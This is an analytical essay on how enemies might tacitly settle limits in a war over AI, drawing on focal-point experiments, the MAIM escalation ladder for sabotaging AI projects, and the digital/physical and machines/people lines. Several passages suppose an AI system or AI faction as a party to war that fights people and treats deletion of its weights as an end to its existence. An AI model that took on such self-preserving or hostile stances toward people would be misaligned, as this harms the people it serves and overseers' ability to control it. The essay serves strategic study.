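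Unlike the letters X and Y, a river or a coastline bears on who should get what, because it lies nearer to one army than to the other. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) built a game with cues of this kind. Two players each had a base on a nine-by-nine grid that also held discs worth money. Each player privately claimed some discs and kept them unless both had claimed the same disc, in which case neither earned anything. In some games one disc lay nearer to each base, and in others distance gave no cue about who should claim which disc. The table shows the share of the available money that a pair of players could expect to earn in the games with two discs.

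| Value of the two discs | Distance gives no help | One disc nearer each base | Gain from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 46.7% | 84.4% | 37.7 points |
| **6 and 5** | 48.6% | 64.8% | 16.2 points |
| **8 and 3** | 45.7% | 51.4% | 5.7 points |
| **10 and 1** | 35.0% | 36.9% | 1.9 points |

Nearness still helped players agree when the discs were worth 6 and 5, although the letters no longer did at that ratio. Just over three-quarters of players claimed the disc nearer to them, well above the belief threshold of one half in Goldstein's table. But the benefit shrank as the discs became more unequal, and at 10 and 1 it was too small to distinguish from chance. With four or eight discs, distance and grouping again made agreement much more likely, and players could also play safe by leaving the middle discs unclaimed.

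These results weaken Schelling's claim that a line can hold even if it discriminates against one side, but they do not refute it. In unequal games, one player ends up with less and would also have preferred the other option. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews an experiment that separated these two difficulties. In its cover story, a couple must meet for dinner without communicating. In one version, the wife prefers pizza and the husband curry. In the other, they must choose between two pizza restaurants, so she will enjoy the meal more than he does wherever they meet. Players matched more often in the second version, even when one player earned 17 and the other 4. Matching was easier still when the payments were equal, so inequality hindered matching, but less than conflict over where to meet did.

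A lopsided limit is therefore most likely to fail when the disadvantaged side can point to another line that suits it better. Schelling's map had no serious alternative to the river. The same review describes a game with two obvious answers. Two players had to split £10, which they could collect only by pooling four aces. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent asked for half the money. When one player held three, the obvious answers were to divide the money equally or in proportion to the aces. About half of the players with three aces asked for £5 and 12 per cent asked for £7.50, while 24 per cent asked for £6, a compromise that fits neither principle.

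In the experiments that Isoni and colleagues review, players relied on nearness less often when they did not know which disc was worth more to whom. This suggests that doubt about whom a line favours makes people less likely to converge on it, though one might expect doubt to help because nobody would know whether to object. That is discouraging for war limits, because governments seldom know in advance how much a restraint will hurt them or their enemy.

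A message from one player can help pairs converge much more than any cue. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) used a game in which matching on one option paid the first player 600 points and the second 200, and matching on the other reversed the payoffs. Without communication, pairs settled on the first player's favourite 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 96 per cent when the first player could send a non-binding message saying which option they would choose. It was 62 per cent when the first player sent no message but chose earlier, even though the second player could not see the choice. Both players knew who had gone first, and that was enough to suggest whose favourite to pick.

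The results differed when players could communicate both ways, watching each other's claims for 90 seconds and adjusting their own. They first made sure all the money was claimed, then tried to divide it evenly. Nearness mattered mainly for deciding who got the larger share when an even split was impossible. Schelling had expected conspicuous lines to keep most of their influence in open negotiation, but these players gave more weight to efficiency and fairness. Enemies who manage to talk may therefore reject a line they would have accepted without talking.

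### Players from different cultures

Fairness stands out more to some people than to others. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, recruited more than a thousand people online, most of them in India or the United States. Pairs had to choose the same colour out of three. Purple paid the second player more than the first, orange did the reverse, and green paid both the same but slightly less in total. Participants in the United States chose green more often, and participants in India chose the unequal colours more often. Indian participants were more likely to follow a prompt when it drew attention to one of the unequal colours, while American participants responded more when it pointed to green.

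Jackson and Xing also varied whether the two players came from the same country. When they did, players predicted their partner's choice better, matched more often and earned more. According to the Santa Fe Institute, players from different countries differed in both their strategies and their expectations of the other player. If enemies differ in this way, one may treat a conspicuous but unequal line as settled while the other is still looking for an equal one.

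In *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, Camera, Gilmore and colleagues found that playing across cultures could improve Chinese and American participants' results in a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Goldstein's war table has the same structure, so this experiment concerns whether players trust each other to hold back, while Jackson and Xing's concerns which of several options they will settle on. People from different cultures may therefore trust each other as much as compatriots do but still have more trouble settling on the same option.

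Averages can hide such differences. In *Collectivism-individualism*, Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020) asked 93 students in Israel and 95 in China to assign circles on a board to one of two squares, trying to match an unseen partner from their own university. The average chance of a match over ten boards was .52 in both groups, but on one symmetrical board it was .74 among the Israelis and .49 among the Chinese. The researchers suggest that Israelis treat the right-hand side as a focal point when nothing else distinguishes the options.

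The study did not pair Israelis with Chinese, but the figures for that board allow a rough estimate. If players were choosing between two answers, the Israelis' rate of .74 means that about 85 per cent of them gave the same one, while the Chinese split about evenly. A mixed pair would then match only half the time. The Israelis could not tell from playing each other that their usual answer had stopped working.

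About 64 per cent of the Israelis and 83 per cent of the Chinese consistently favoured either assigning circles to the nearest square or giving each square the same number of circles. Rules based on distance and number may therefore be more widely shared across countries than a habit of preferring the right-hand side. However, this evidence comes from only two groups of students, both of whom had grown up with maps, borders and arithmetic.

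### From student games to war

Experiments in this field are highly controlled and have low stakes, so a percentage from these games is not an estimate of the chance that two armies will stop at the same line. The largest prize in Parravano and Poulsen's experiment was £18. In one of the games that Crawford and colleagues ran, based on Chicago skyscrapers, the instructions in their web appendix told participants to imagine both the opponent and the game. *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a news report on Jackson and Xing's study, called it a "highly controlled, low-stakes setting".

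The games probably understate the pull of a well-established limit. Experimenters use bare labels and have people play only once so that habit and reputation cannot affect the result, but in war, decades of precedent can support a limit. Governments also decide in groups. When Sitzia and Zheng (2019) had pairs of people play as a single side, the pairs chose the conspicuous option more often than individuals did, especially when the payments were nearly equal.

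In another respect, the games are too easy. When two players in the laboratory choose different options, both get nothing, so neither gains by going further than the other expected. But an army that advances past a line while its enemy stops there may gain a great deal. Most of these experiments therefore test whether people can find the same line, and give little evidence of whether they would keep to it.

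Schelling's proposed contest, in which players try to write down the same limits on nuclear weapons, would come closer to the real problem. A test of a limit for an actual war should use players from both sides, preferably people who would give the orders, and each side should have some reason to prefer a different answer. The researcher would then have to compare answers across the two sides, because officers who trained together may agree almost perfectly on a limit that has never occurred to their enemy.

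## Judging the line between digital and physical attack

The first of the four limits bans physical attacks but allows digital attacks, however much damage they do. It is doubtful that an AI power would still respect this limit after a digital attack had hurt it as badly as a bomb could. AI strategists have already drawn the line between digital and physical attack on an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts ordered by severity, with thresholds between the steps.

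### A ladder for attacks on AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state that races to build superintelligence before its rivals. The state may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and they probably can, because an AI project is much easier to spy on and sabotage than to defend. A government that expects sabotage may decide not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

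Others are less sure that the threat of sabotage would work. The essay *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* points out that the whole plan depends on how credible sabotage is as a deterrent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the standoff would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

The ladder has four named thresholds. In the table, each step after the first takes its name from the threshold a state crosses to reach it.

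| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| **Covert sabotage** | Stealing a model's weights, secretly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| **Overt sabotage** | Digital attacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| **Physical attack** | Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants |
| **Broader hostilities** | A large attack on many data centres, threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI |

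The steps just below and just above the physical threshold have the same targets and differ only in the means of attack. The covert and overt steps differ in how visible the attack is. Training an AI model is unpredictable even without interference, so its developers may blame a disappointing result on bad luck rather than an attack.

MAIM depends on a willingness to escalate, and ranking these acts does not commit any state to stop at one of them. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that having several steps gives the threatened state a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one. But if attackers escalate whenever a digital attack fails, a country that protects its computers well gives its enemies a reason to bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.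 They want states to develop better digital weapons to avoid resorting to bombs, so on their view the limit on physical attacks lasts only as long as digital sabotage works.

### Why the line might hold

The best argument for the limit comes from Schelling's theory of focal points. *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* (Farrell and Glaser, 2017) suggests that the difference between digital and physical attack may be becoming one. If so, a government that answers a digital attack with a missile will seem to have escalated, even if the missile does no more damage.

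In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans think this way. Almost 1,100 people each read about an attack on American infrastructure. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) sets out nine scenarios, all involving a power plant, in which a digital, conventional or nuclear attack caused economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Comparing attacks with the same effects shows how much the means of attack affected people's responses.

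When the attack killed thousands of Americans and only the means varied, 42 per cent of respondents supported air strikes in response to a digital attack, compared with 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear one. Respondents were thus more restrained after a digital attack, though many still supported air strikes. With about 120 people per scenario, the 13-point gap between digital and conventional attack has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, though Kreps and Schneider report a statistically significant difference overall.

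Kreps and Schneider suggest several explanations. It is harder to tell who launched a digital attack, the deaths may come days later when power or water runs out, and there is no explosion to frighten people. Respondents may also have been unable to imagine a digital attack that killed thousands, because none ever had. If that is the main reason, the first such attack could end the restraint.

Later experiments find that the means of attack matters, but they differ on how much. In *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026), 1,046 Americans each rated twenty possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. The strikes varied in the weapon, the odds of success and the number of deaths. When the odds and deaths were equal, people preferred digital weapons, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They evidently saw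 digital weapons as a separate category. But they were also more willing to use them, so a ban on physical attack would leave each side free to use the weapons its public objects to least.

Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023) that Americans prefer to answer a digital attack in kind, but will escalate as deaths and economic damage mount. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, in *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), found that damage had no such effect. Responses in their survey depended most on how covert the attack was, meaning how certain the victim was about who did it and how soon the victim found out. This difference matters for limiting a war. If people forgive digital attacks because they doubt who is responsible, they may be less forgiving in an open war, when the enemy is the obvious suspect.

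In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, the same two researchers, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), later surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who may one day have to make such decisions. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either digital or armed, and the attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group that Iran sponsored, or a group with no known sponsor. A third of the cadets who read about a digital attack chose a physical response, while only 12 per cent of those who read about an armed attack chose a digital one. But the harshest response, a physical strike on a state, was about 8 percentage points less popular after a digital attack than after an armed one.

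These figures give a rough idea of how far a government could rely on the line. If an enemy's leaders were like the cadets, there would be about a 67 per cent chance that they would answer a deadly digital attack without physical force. That is above the belief threshold of 50 per cent in Goldstein's table, but below the 83 per cent that applies when going to total war alone is worth .38. The cadets considered a small incident far from home, and they might show less restraint if their own country were attacked.

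War games point to more restraint than the surveys do. Researchers who ran 277 games with security officials, business people and students reported in the Washington Post that teams were reluctant to escalate with digital weapons and preferred to use them for a proportionate response. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) likewise concludes that digital operations offer governments a way out of a crisis. President Donald Trump took this way out in 2019, when he responded to Iranian aggression with digital operations.

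### Means and effects

A limit can depend on the means of attack or on its effects. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) gives the bans on nuclear and chemical weapons as examples of thresholds based on means, and attacks on civilians or the invasion of a country as examples based on effects. For digital attack, the effects seem more relevant, because people who lose electricity care little whether a bomb or a computer program cut it off. But effects vary by degree, so a rule against "serious" damage leaves each side to guess what the other considers serious. A rule allowing some gas in the Second World War would have created a similar problem. Leal and Musgrave found "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks in the public's mind, according to The World's *Ladder theory* (2022).

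In international law, the line depends on an operation's effects. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other but lets them defend themselves against an armed attack. In 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice used an act's "scale and effects" to separate armed attacks from lesser incidents. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by legal experts, applies this standard to digital operations, counting one as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, quote a similar test that Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, set out in 2012.

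The law is unsettled. According to Allison and colleagues, the general view is that a digital operation must have physical effects before its victim may use force in self-defence, but the updated *Tallinn Manual* suggests that severe disruption of infrastructure might be enough. They add that no current international law bans digital weapons.

The law does not require the victim of a digital attack to respond digitally. If the attack is grave enough to count as an armed attack, the victim may respond with missiles, provided the response is necessary and proportionate. A government that wants to cross the line into physical attack after a deadly digital attack therefore has a respectable legal argument. This legal standard also mainly governs when a state may begin to use force. Once a war is under way, the law restricts what each side may attack and how much harm it may do to civilians, whether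 its attacks are digital or physical.

Governments also have an interest in judging their own digital attacks by the means used and their enemies' by the effects. Schneider shows this problem in American strategy, which needs two thresholds. The United States wants a low one to keep rivals from answering its routine digital operations with violence, and a high one to deter large-scale digital attacks against it. If each side tries to maintain both thresholds, the two will expect different responses to the same act.

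### Three hard cases

The first case is a digital attack that destroys chips through their cooling. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so an intruder who stopped the cooling and disabled the safeguards that shut down overheating chips might ruin thousands of them without entering the building. Hendrycks and colleagues name cooling systems as a target for overt digital attacks. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that attacks on cooling and power controls reach the same targets as physical strikes. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged machinery in Iran's nuclear programme, is a precedent. TRENDS's *Has Iran Exposed Everything?* contrasts Stuxnet with Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026, which used physical force to disable digital systems.

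A limit based on means would allow a digital attack that destroys chips by disabling their cooling, while a limit based on effects would treat it like a small bombing raid. The victim loses the same chips either way, and if it has no comparable digital weapon, it must accept the loss or be the first to use physical force. But the victim can infer something from the means about what the enemy may do next. An enemy that has fired one missile into a country can fire another at almost anything within range, whereas one that has exploited a flaw in a cooling system may not find another elsewhere, and the victim can repair the first. A government could therefore reasonably respond more mildly to the digital attack, even though the damage is the same.

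Cutting the power to hospitals is more likely to break the limit. Data centres often share a grid with everyone else, so an attack on one's power supply may also black out a city. Allison and colleagues recount how a digital attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 left more than 230,000 people without power in freezing weather. They also cite the 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital network as one of the rare cases in which a digital attack may have caused casualties indirectly. The attacker cannot predict such harm well, because hospital generators may work for days, for an hour or not at all.

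A rule based on effects would forbid this attack if it killed enough people, but neither side could know the number in advance, and they might dispute it afterwards. A rule based on means would permit the attack however many people it killed. But the attack would put the victim in much the same position as the people in Kreps and Schneider's survey, 42 per cent of whom wanted air strikes. Enemies could close this gap by also banning attacks on people, but that is a separate limit with its own problems.

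Deleting a model's weights would do no physical damage, but it might hurt an AI power more than either of the other attacks. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the chips cannot run the model without them. Hendrycks and colleagues put "deleting code" one step below physical attack and do not discuss the loss of weights separately.

Suppose an AI power has ten equal data centres and needs all of them for four months to train its main model. A bomb destroys one, which takes two years to rebuild. The country loses 24 data-centre-months of computing but can keep running the model on the other nine. If an intruder instead deletes every copy of the weights, retraining takes 40 data-centre-months, and everything that relied on the model stops working for four months unless an older version can replace it. An army that used the model to plan operations and steer drones could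 lose both abilities on the same day.

The figures are invented, and if one intact copy of the weights survived on a disconnected drive, the loss would last only as long as it took to reload the model. Each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the model, but a country that keeps few copies to guard against theft is more vulnerable to deletion. An attacker who quietly corrupts the weights may do more harm than one who deletes them, since the owner could copy the fault into every backup before noticing it.

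An AI system that is a party to the war would have little reason to see digital attack as milder than physical attack, because deleting all its weights would end its existence, while bombing some of its chips would only slow it down. A ban that covered only physical attacks would protect the system's human enemies from the weapons they fear most, but would still permit a war of extermination against the system, which is the one kind of war that Schelling's theory leaves out.

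### Attribution and speed

A state breaches this limit only by attacking physically, and a missile or drone is usually easy to notice and often easy to trace. Breaches are therefore easier to judge than under a limit based on the damage done by digital attacks, where investigators may need weeks to work out what happened. A fire in a data centre is harder to interpret, because it could result from an accident, malicious code or arson, and only arson would cross the line. A victim that guesses wrong may retaliate for a breach that never occurred, as Britain and Germany did when bombs fell on the wrong towns in 1940.

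Doubt about who is responsible for an attack tends to restrain people. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a survey of 2,025 Americans, support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain, though the effect depended on the suspect. An attacker may also deny an attack that everyone knows it committed. Sukin and Hedgecock found that cadets were more likely to escalate after such attacks, though to milder forms of retaliation. Part of this difference comes from their definition of escalation, which included any move from digital to physical means. Cadets who read about an armed attack could not escalate in that way.

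A government may not have time to resolve its doubts in a crisis. An attacker can spend months hiding malicious code in an enemy's systems and then trigger it everywhere at once. A government that fears losing its communications or its AI models in the first minutes of a war has a reason to use its missiles while it still can. This raises the value of attacking first, so each side needs more confidence in the other to show restraint.

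Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that digital weapons release pressure in peacetime, because they give governments a way to act without killing anyone, but can make war more likely in an acute crisis. Most of the reassuring evidence about digital attacks comes from years when the states involved were not fighting each other, so it may not apply when this limit would matter most.

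### The limit against the six tests

The limit is easy to recognise. Almost anyone can tell a missile from a computer program, and "no physical attack" is as simple a rule as "no gas". But some cases are unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues class an insider who tampers with a chip factory as a covert saboteur, two steps below physical attack, but the factory's owner might well call it a physical attack. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions other ways to disable a data centre without a strike, such as interfering with satellites or the supply chain. Two enemies might agree on the rule but disagree about whether a shipment of sabotaged chips breaks it.

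Breaches of the line between digital and physical attack are mostly observable, because missile and drone attacks are conspicuous. On-site sabotage is harder to observe, so a state that wanted to cheat would probably start there.

This also means that there are intermediate steps between a digital attack and an air raid, such as cutting a cable, sending an arsonist or flying a single drone into a transformer. Schneider places covert strikes and strikes by unmanned aircraft well below invasion on her own escalation ladder, and is unsure where to place digital operations with violent effects. A state could therefore approach the line with increasingly destructive digital attacks, then cross it with a physical attack that did less harm than the last digital one.

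Whether both sides could answer a physical attack in kind depends on who is fighting. The United States and China each could, but an AI system that controls no weapons would have to rely on digital retaliation. Vulnerability to digital attack also varies. Kreps and Schneider note that the United States may be more vulnerable to a major digital attack than less connected enemies such as North Korea, so an exchange that stayed digital could favour the weaker state.

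The precedent for keeping digital conflict from turning physical is good in peacetime but poor in war. The United States has mostly answered digital attacks with diplomacy, legal action and economic measures, and Schneider cites two statistical studies that found no sign of escalation after digital operations. In the best-known exception, in May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging fire, so the strike did not turn a digital conflict into a physical one. But states already at war have used digital weapons alongside bombs, not in place of them. Once the shooting has started, it is too late for a ban on all physical attack, and the enemies would need a narrower limit.

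The limit's greatest weakness is that it does not cap how much a side can lose while obeying it. A country whose main model has been destroyed, or whose hospitals have no power, may find restraint worse than a physical war it might win. The side losing the digital contest will always have the most reason to cross the line. An AI power can reduce this danger without its enemy's cooperation by keeping protected copies of its models' weights offline and by giving hospitals a power supply independent of the grid its data centres use. Both measures reduce the harm a permitted attack can do, making it easier to keep obeying the limit afterwards.

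## Judging the line between machines and people

A ban on physical attack would still let each side kill people by digital means. Under the second of the four limits, each side may destroy the other's compute with bombs or code, but may not attack people with any weapon.

Which people the line could protect depends on whether human soldiers are fighting. If they are, the most that enemies could settle on is to spare civilians. If machines did all the fighting, the enemies could try a stricter rule under which nobody dies. In 1962 the United States proposed something close to the civilian rule for nuclear war, and the Soviet Union turned it down.

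### The "no cities" doctrine

When Robert McNamara became US secretary of defence in January 1961, the American plan for nuclear war was to fire nearly everything at once, at cities as well as military bases. He regarded this as "spasm war", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. Within weeks he adopted a "no cities" doctrine, which aimed American weapons at the enemy's forces. He told NATO leaders about it in May 1962 and the public a month later, in a graduation speech at the University of Michigan, which the association reprinted as *McNamara's “No Cities” Speech* (2011).

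McNamara said that if the Soviet Union launched a major attack on NATO, the United States should try to destroy Soviet forces and not the Soviet population, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society later. That would give Soviet leaders the "strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities", since they would still have cities to lose. The proposal was a form of tacit bargaining that began before the war and needed neither a treaty nor a Soviet reply.

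Soviet leaders still replied within six weeks, when Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii, a former chief of the Soviet general staff, published an article called "A Suicidal Strategy". *Soviet Strategy at the Crossroads* (Wolfe, 1964), a RAND Corporation study, found that Soviet writers consistently dismissed such ideas as an attempt to invent "rules for waging a nuclear war". Soviet doctrine called for striking military and civilian targets at the same time, although it gave priority to the enemy's nuclear weapons.

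Wolfe suggests two reasons. Soviet leaders assumed that both sides in such a war would have unlimited aims, so neither would, in Nikita Khrushchev's words, "concede defeat before resorting to the use of all weapons". They may also have known that they had the weaker missile force, and a weaker force deters better by threatening cities than by promising to spare them. Soviet writers also argued that a strategy of destroying the enemy's forces could work only as a surprise first strike, since hitting a silo achieves nothing once its missile has been launched. An American promise to spare cities could therefore sound to them like a plan to start the war.

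The Soviet refusal was not quite complete. Wolfe noticed that Soviet writers disliked appearing less humane than the Americans. One general, writing for foreign readers in early 1964, boasted that Soviet weapons could destroy an aggressor's bases, launching sites and military centres, but did not mention cities. A government can also publicly reject a limit to keep its threats frightening and still observe it in a war.

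McNamara soon played down the doctrine. The European allies, especially France, wanted any attack on Europe to trigger the full American response automatically. France was also building a small nuclear force that could threaten little except cities, and McNamara had said in his speech that using such a force against a major nuclear power would be "tantamount to suicide". Many people also feared that sparing cities would make a nuclear war easier to start.

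The doctrine also set no limit on the number of weapons, because every new Soviet missile was another target. The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles and McNamara allowed it 1,000, according to an interview at the National Security Archive with William Kaufmann, an analyst who had helped develop "no cities". McNamara turned to "assured destruction", which required American forces to be able to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. Its supporters thought it limited the size of the arsenal, but Kaufmann disagreed.

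American war plans kept some options short of all-out attack, and in the 1970s another secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, returned to "no cities"-style targeting. The doctrine had dropped out of declared policy largely because of alliance politics and budgets. We can infer little from those peacetime pressures about whether two enemies at war would have spared each other's cities.

### Data centres far from cities

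During the Cold War the superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from large cities, on the principle of "city avoidance". Hendrycks and colleagues, in their account of MAIM, want AI powers to do the same with large data centres. If a rival then bombs a data centre to stop a dangerous project, few bystanders die, and the victim has less reason to treat the attack as the start of an unlimited war.

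The advice suits data centres better than it suited silos. Destroying a hardened silo took a nuclear weapon, and by the end of the 1970s American officials thought the fallout from an attack on silos alone could kill millions. A conventional missile can wreck a data centre without hurting anyone a few miles away. The chips used to train a model also do not need to be near its users. But serving those users is faster from nearby, and many large sites are already near cities. The world's biggest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington.

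Hendrycks and colleagues would also spare some machines. They propose inspections to distinguish a project that threatens other states from data centres that only run consumer services, so that a rival need not sabotage both. An AI inspector could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was developing a dangerous new model, without revealing company secrets. But many chips can run consumer services one week and train a model the next, so the finding could quickly go out of date.

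Placing machines in remote areas also makes an attack on them easier to justify. A government that cares most about keeping its machines may therefore prefer to leave them in the suburbs, where nearby residents serve as an unwilling shield. This conflicts with humanitarian law, under which states should keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as they can.

Moving the machines to a remote site may mean moving the engineers there too. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a proposed American crash programme to build superintelligence as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers. They argue that many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, so a Chinese missile might kill Chinese citizens. The German rocket centre at Peenemünde, on a remote stretch of the Baltic coast, also housed its scientists near their equipment. When British bombers attacked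 it in August 1943, one of their aiming points was the scientists' housing estate. Many of the bombs fell on a nearby camp instead and killed hundreds of foreign labourers.

### Why death could mark the line

A government can replace a destroyed data centre, at great expense, but not the people killed in an attack. Enemies have sometimes acted on that difference without discussing it. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone. An Iranian commander said that his forces had chosen not to fire at a nearby American aircraft with about 35 people on board. President Trump said that he had then called off air strikes on Iran because a general expected them to kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Both men had reason to present themselves as restrained, and their countries were not at war. But each seems to have expected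 the other to understand the difference between destroying an unmanned aircraft and killing people.

The limit is also written into humanitarian law, which officers on both sides have probably studied. The law forbids attacks on civilians and permits attacks on military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage. A data centre that runs an army's planning model would be a military objective, but civilian technicians inside it would keep their civilian status.

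Attackers are also supposed to give a warning when circumstances permit. Warning a data centre gives up less military advantage than usual, because technicians can leave the building in minutes but the owner can't move a hundred thousand chips in an afternoon. The attacker loses more if it also wants to destroy the model, since the owner could use the time to copy the weights somewhere else.

The law still allows an attack that will kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Enemies will disagree about what is excessive, and neither can see what the other expected. The limit on bombing cities broke down in 1940 partly because it too depended on intentions.

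### Why the line is hard to keep

Technicians and guards work in data centres day and night. Suppose each strike, even with every precaution, has a 10% chance of killing somebody. The chance that nobody has died falls below 50% after seven strikes and to about 12% after twenty. A rule that nobody dies would probably not last through a long campaign, even if both sides tried to keep it.

Civilian services often run on the same machines. On 8 October 2026 Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data centre in the Russian town of Sasovo. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and the site shut down completely. Users then reported problems with Russian Railways, the phone company MegaFon and T-Bank, among others. The attack kept to the limit in the literal sense, but a failure of phones or payments can kill someone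 hundreds of miles away who needs an ambulance or medicine.

Deaths of that kind are very hard to count. In a region of 5 million people, where about 1 per cent of the population dies each year, roughly 410 people die in any three days. If a three-day outage raised the death rate by 5 per cent, about 20 more would die, but the three-day total varies by about that much by chance. Neither the victim nor the attacker could show in time whether the attack had killed anyone.

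Engineers are a harder problem, because an enemy may want to kill them. A country can replace lost chips, but the people who know how to train a leading model may be few. Governments have followed this reasoning before. Around the time of Stuxnet, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. In June 2025 Israel openly killed at least nine more. The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme is probably the closest precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project. An enemy would have less reason to kill engineers if AI systems did most of their work.

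An attacker can also use people without killing them. Hendrycks and colleagues list extorted insiders among the means of sabotage. Threatening an engineer's family to get at a model's weights kills no one, but most people would call it an attack on the family. Enemies who had settled on "machines, not people" as a limit might not have settled whether it rules out such threats.

### Zelensky's statement

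On the day of the Sasovo strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine publicly drew a line of this sort. He said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and that "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, 2026, *We always respond in kind*). He said Ukraine would also respond to two Russian strikes that had killed about sixty people, at least five of them children, but according to Meduza he stressed that it would never target children.

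He treated data centres as a matter of reciprocity, which implies that Ukraine could stop if Russia did. His promise about children was unconditional, and he made it just after Russian strikes had killed some. Such a promise holds even when the enemy behaves badly, but it gives the enemy no reason to behave better, because Russian children are safe whatever Russia does. McNamara had used the opposite method, protecting American cities by keeping Soviet ones under threat.

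Zelensky also chose children, a much narrower group than "people" or even "civilians". This group is easier to recognise, because nobody can plausibly claim that a child is a military asset, as they might of an engineer. He did not say how Ukraine would respond to the deaths of adults. His statement also covered only what Ukraine aims at, and a bomb meant for something else can still kill a child.

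### Which side has people to lose

Both states have people to lose, so if one broke the limit by killing civilians, the other could respond in kind. But the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, forbids this even as a reprisal. A government that will not kill civilians has to respond in some other way, perhaps by destroying more of the enemy's machines. The enemy may find that easier to bear, and so have less to fear from breaking the limit.

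States may also differ in how much they lose while the limit holds. If one relies on a few enormous data centres and the other on a large army, the first exposes its main strength to enemy missiles and the second exposes very little. Soviet leaders made a similar complaint in 1962 about "no cities", which suited the side with more missiles.

In a war between two AI factions, the people in danger may be bystanders who belong to neither. A faction could usually spare them without giving up much, but it would have little reason to retaliate if the other side killed them, because it would suffer no loss itself. This changes if one faction depends on human technicians or allies. Its enemy then gains by attacking them, and may have no people of its own whom the faction could attack in return.

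The limit is most lopsided when an AI faction fights people. As Goldstein observes, the AI side may have no civilians, so people would give up nothing by promising to spare civilians, while the AI side would give up its most frightening threat and leave its own machines open to attack. The AI side might therefore have no reason to observe the limit, even if it were sure that people would.

### Ranking it against a ban on striking data centres

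Some governments will want to protect both their people and their data centres, and an enemy could in principle spare both. But under a limit that allows attacks on machines but not on people, each side accepts attacks on its machines in exchange for its people's safety, and a ban on striking data centres withdraws that concession. A government that proposes both limits without saying which takes priority leaves its enemy to guess whether bombing a data centre is allowed.

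Putting data centres far from people makes strikes on them less deadly, which helps keep a war over machines from becoming a war on people. But it also removes one of the stronger reasons not to strike them at all.

Ranking the two limits would remove the ambiguity. A government could say that data centres are off limits, and that people remain off limits even if data centres are attacked. Zelensky made his statement at that second stage, when the two countries were already bombing each other's data centres. Announcing the order in advance weakens the first limit, because an enemy that expects the war to stop at the second has less to fear from crossing the first. The reverse order is hard to defend, because an enemy that has begun to kill civilians deliberately is unlikely to spare data centres.

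### The limit against the six tests

The results depend on which rule the enemies adopt.

| | Spare civilians | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable** | Mostly, but enemies may dispute the status of engineers | Yes |
| **Observable** | Deaths yes, intentions no | Direct deaths yes, indirect deaths seldom |
| **Two-sided** | Between states, if they are willing to retaliate | Between states, if they are willing to retaliate |
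| **Affordable** | For states with strength beyond their compute | Only if machines do the fighting |
| **Free of halfway stops** | No | Yes, until the first accident |
| **Backed by precedent** | Strong in law, poor in practice | Almost none |

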